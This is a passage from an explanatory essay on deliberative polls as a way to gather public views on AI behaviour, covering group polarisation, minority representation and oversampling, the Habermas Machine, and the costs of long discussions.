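| | After | 72.7% | 7.4% | 16.0% | 3.9% |
| The glasses work out what to record but ask permission first | Before | 29.4% | 14.4% | 41.3% | 14.9% |
| | After | 32.9% | 16.7% | 46.0% | 4.4% |

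The average rating of the second proposal rose only from 5.57 to 5.61 out of 10, but support and opposition both grew as undecided people made up their minds. An operator who kept only the average would have missed this change.

The discussions also help explain why someone might support the first proposal. Participants pointed out that glasses that work without constant permission could help people with disabilities, such as by reading text aloud to those who can't see well. As with the blind users and the page layout, a few people may have much more at stake than everyone else. The poll still counts each of them once, but the transcripts record a reason that the glasses' designers could act on.

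The wearables poll provides weaker evidence of what caused the changes than America in One Room does. It had a control group, but the published comparison of the two groups covers only how similar they were at the start. The results tables compare participants' answers with their own earlier answers.

A second poll, on AI agents, had 503 participants in the US and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were more cautious about medical and financial ones, but were more open to these if the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) summarises the same findings but gives no percentages. It reports that participants "favored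 culturally tailored AI agents" but not whether 5% or 45% disagreed, so a summary can omit a minority even when the poll counted it properly.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the third poll, which was about Colorado's law on automated decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare. The poll had 202 participants from across the US and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

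### Do small groups pull people towards the majority?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warns in *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* about group polarisation, in which people who discuss an issue tend to end up further in the direction they already leaned. People in a group that leans towards X will hear more arguments for X, and some will want to fit in. If this happened in deliberative polls, removing the financial reward for agreement wouldn't achieve much.

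Researchers, Fishkin among them, looked for such effects in 21 deliberative polls. The data cover 372 small groups and 139 issues, or 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. With opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, they measured

$$H = s_1 - s_2, \qquad P = \pm(\bar A_2 - \bar A_1), \qquad D = \pm(\bar A_2 - \bar A_1)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of opinion in the group, $\bar A$ is the group's average, and 1 and 2 mean before and after. $H$ is positive if opinions became more alike (homogenisation). The researchers choose the sign of $P$ so that it is positive if the average moved towards the nearer end of the scale (polarisation). They choose the sign of $D$ so that it is positive if the average moved towards the starting position of the group's advantaged members (domination).

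Suppose seven people start at 0.8 and three at 0.2, and the three move to 0.4 while nobody else changes. The standard deviation falls from 0.275 to 0.183, so $H$ is 0.092. The average rises from 0.62 to 0.68, so $P$ is 0.06. If the seven are also the better-educated members, $D$ is 0.06 as well. The actual results were much smaller.

| Effect | How often it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
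| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination by gender, education, income or all three combined | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

The average person's opinions moved by about 0.2, but not consistently towards an extreme or towards the views of men, richer people or better-educated people. The researchers argue that social pressure would have made all three effects common and strong, while an honest weighing of arguments should produce each about half the time.

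This is good evidence against the strongest version of Sunstein's worry, at least for groups with balanced briefings and no vote. The slight homogenisation is harder to interpret, because $H$ can rise for good or bad reasons. It rises if everyone switches to Y after a nurse explains that X recommends an unsafe dose, but also if three people who like blunt answers tire of defending them.

### Whose way of speaking is heard

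These measures don't capture a problem raised by the political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young, who argue that deliberation rewards calm, orderly and impersonal argument. This style comes more easily to people with more education and status, so others may get a turn to speak and still not be taken seriously. Sanders suggests giving more room to testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to turn it into an argument for a common position. Young would similarly give more weight to storytelling, rhetoric and greetings that acknowledge the other person.

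Supporters of deliberative polls have a partial reply. Alice Siu of Stanford's lab found that advantaged and disadvantaged participants spoke for about the same length of time. In the 21 polls, the two groups tended to move towards each other's views, and the advantaged moved slightly further, whether advantage was defined by gender, education or income. Participants also discuss personal experience. America in One Room included only registered voters, and so no undocumented immigrants, but many participants talked about undocumented relatives or acquaintances. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the US legally fell from 79% to 40%.

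However, people who get equal speaking time may still not be listened to equally, and an average opinion can't show whether people listened. Someone the group ignores might leave with the same view they brought, and this would count as no domination. The researchers also didn't test for domination by race, first language or disability. A more direct test would give different groups the same argument in different styles of speech and compare how much it changed their answers.

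Software can share out speaking time, but some participants may suspect it of steering the discussion. In the wearables poll, an automated moderator managed the speaking queue and nudged quiet people to contribute. Over 90% of participants agreed that it gave everyone the opportunity to take part, but 20% agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. In Dallas, where the moderators were human, more than 90% strongly disagreed with a similar statement.

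### Minorities too small for the room

Random selection gives everyone the same chance of an invitation, but a small minority may still be missing from most of the discussions. If a group is 2% of the public, the chance that 25 people picked at random include none of its members is

$$0.98^{25} \approx 0.60$$

Suppose a poll divides 500 participants into 20 groups of 25, and about ten participants (2%) belong to the minority. On average, about twelve groups would have no minority member, six would have one and two would have more than one. Most participants would therefore never hear from the minority directly, and a minority member would usually be the only one in their group. With groups of 13, as in Dallas, 77% of groups would have no minority member. A random sample of 52 people, the number from Colorado in the AI policy poll, would have a 35% chance of including no one from the minority.

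Real samples can be less representative than random ones because not everyone accepts the invitation. Men, young people, the less educated and the socially marginal are especially likely to be under-represented.

Even when members of a minority attend, there may be too few of them to measure the group's views reliably. In the wearables poll, 4.3% of participants, or about 14 people, hadn't finished high school. After the discussions, they gave an average rating of 1.65 out of 10 to letting companies decide how people use AI glasses at work and school, while high school graduates gave it 5.31. But the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found that comparisons between individual education levels were not statistically significant, so the poll didn't establish whether others like them would agree.

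One remedy is oversampling, which means recruiting a minority in a higher proportion than its share of the population. If 50 of the 500 participants belonged to the 2% minority, only 7% of randomly formed groups of 25 would have no minority member, and the organisers could prevent this by placing two or three in each group. The margin of error for a view that 70% of the minority holds would fall from about 28 percentage points to 13. To estimate what the whole public thinks, the organisers would weight each minority member's answers by 0.2 and everyone else's by 1.09. Oversampling one small group would reduce the precision of the overall results only slightly, to about that of an ordinary random sample of 467 people.

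These weights are unequal, but unlike reliability weights, they restore each group's known share of the population and don't depend on what anyone thinks. Oversampling helps the minority to be heard and measured, while the weights keep its influence on the overall percentages at 2%.

Organisers could also let minority members meet separately before they join the mixed groups. They would have time to work out what they have in common, and each would have talked to another member before having to speak for the minority. But Sunstein would most expect polarisation in a group of like-minded people, so the separate meetings would also need balanced briefings and a moderator. Organisers could test this by randomly choosing which minority members meet separately first, then comparing them with the other minority members on how much they say in the mixed groups and how their confidential answers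 change.

Both remedies require the organisers to know which minorities matter. Age and education are easy to ask about in advance. A census doesn't record whether people like blunt answers, but the first questionnaire could ask them.

### Procedures that ask for an agreed text

Many other forums ask participants for a joint result. Fishkin and colleagues mention citizens' juries, in which up to about two dozen people try to agree on recommendations, and citizens' assemblies, which also end with a recommendation but can be much larger. An agreed text has an advantage over a questionnaire because people can invent an option that nobody offered them. The ten contributors might settle on a chatbot that is tactful unless the user asks for bluntness, and all ten might prefer this to a fixed choice between X and Y. But the need to agree also puts pressure on anyone who disagrees, and readers of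 the final text may not learn that anyone did.

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024, used AI to write statements for small groups. Members of a group each wrote down their opinion on a question. A language model drafted possible statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them, so that the system could select one with broad support. The members then criticised it, and the system revised it. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators.

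The researchers compared the texts numerically to see whose opinions had shaped them. In the revised statements, minority critiques had more weight than the minority's share of the group. In a group of five that split four to one, the dissenter's critique would have more than a fifth of the influence on the revision. The system therefore didn't just write down the majority's view, but it still favours statements that most members are likely to accept, and a statement may acknowledge an objection without changing its recommendation.

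The later AI-assisted polls at Stanford gave software a smaller role. It ran the discussions and helped groups formulate questions for the experts, but participants recorded their conclusions separately in questionnaires. This means nobody has to trust a model to represent dissent fairly. It also means that a compromise reached in one group won't appear in the final percentages unless the questionnaire happens to include it.

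### What flat pay and long discussions cost

Flat pay gives participants no financial reason to prepare well, and counting everyone equally gives no extra influence to people who know more. Learning in the wearables poll was uneven. The share of participants who could identify the definition of an AI "hallucination", a confident false statement by a language model, rose from 38% to 55%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. Such gaps in knowledge matter less for deciding who should control a pair of glasses than they would for deciding the dose of a medicine.

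Careless answers barely change the overall result but can badly distort a small minority's share. Suppose 5% of participants choose between X and Y at random. If 70% of the others prefer X and 30% prefer Y, the recorded split is 69% to 31%. But if only 2% of the others prefer Y, the recorded figure is 4.4%, and more than half of that comes from random answers. An organiser who wants to represent small minorities accurately therefore needs a check on attention, such as a few golden questions.

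The larger drawback is time. Each of the five topics in Dallas had a 90-minute group discussion and a 90-minute session with experts, so each person spent 15 hours to produce 47 final ratings. An annotator who compared one pair of responses every two minutes would make 450 comparisons in that time. A developer who needs preferences on tens of thousands of different pairs can't hold hours of discussion about each one. Flat pay can be used without such long discussions, as it was for the Community Alignment dataset, whose annotators earned a fixed hourly rate.

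A deliberative poll is more practical for a few general choices, such as which guidelines a chatbot should follow or which questions call for expert judgment. Annotators could then apply the results to individual responses. The poll has no decision rule, so the operator would still have to decide how to turn a 70% to 30% split into guidelines. If the operator adopts what most participants prefer, the chatbot will still be tactful every time. Proportional approval voting would avoid this, but only if the final questionnaire asks which guidelines each participant approves of.
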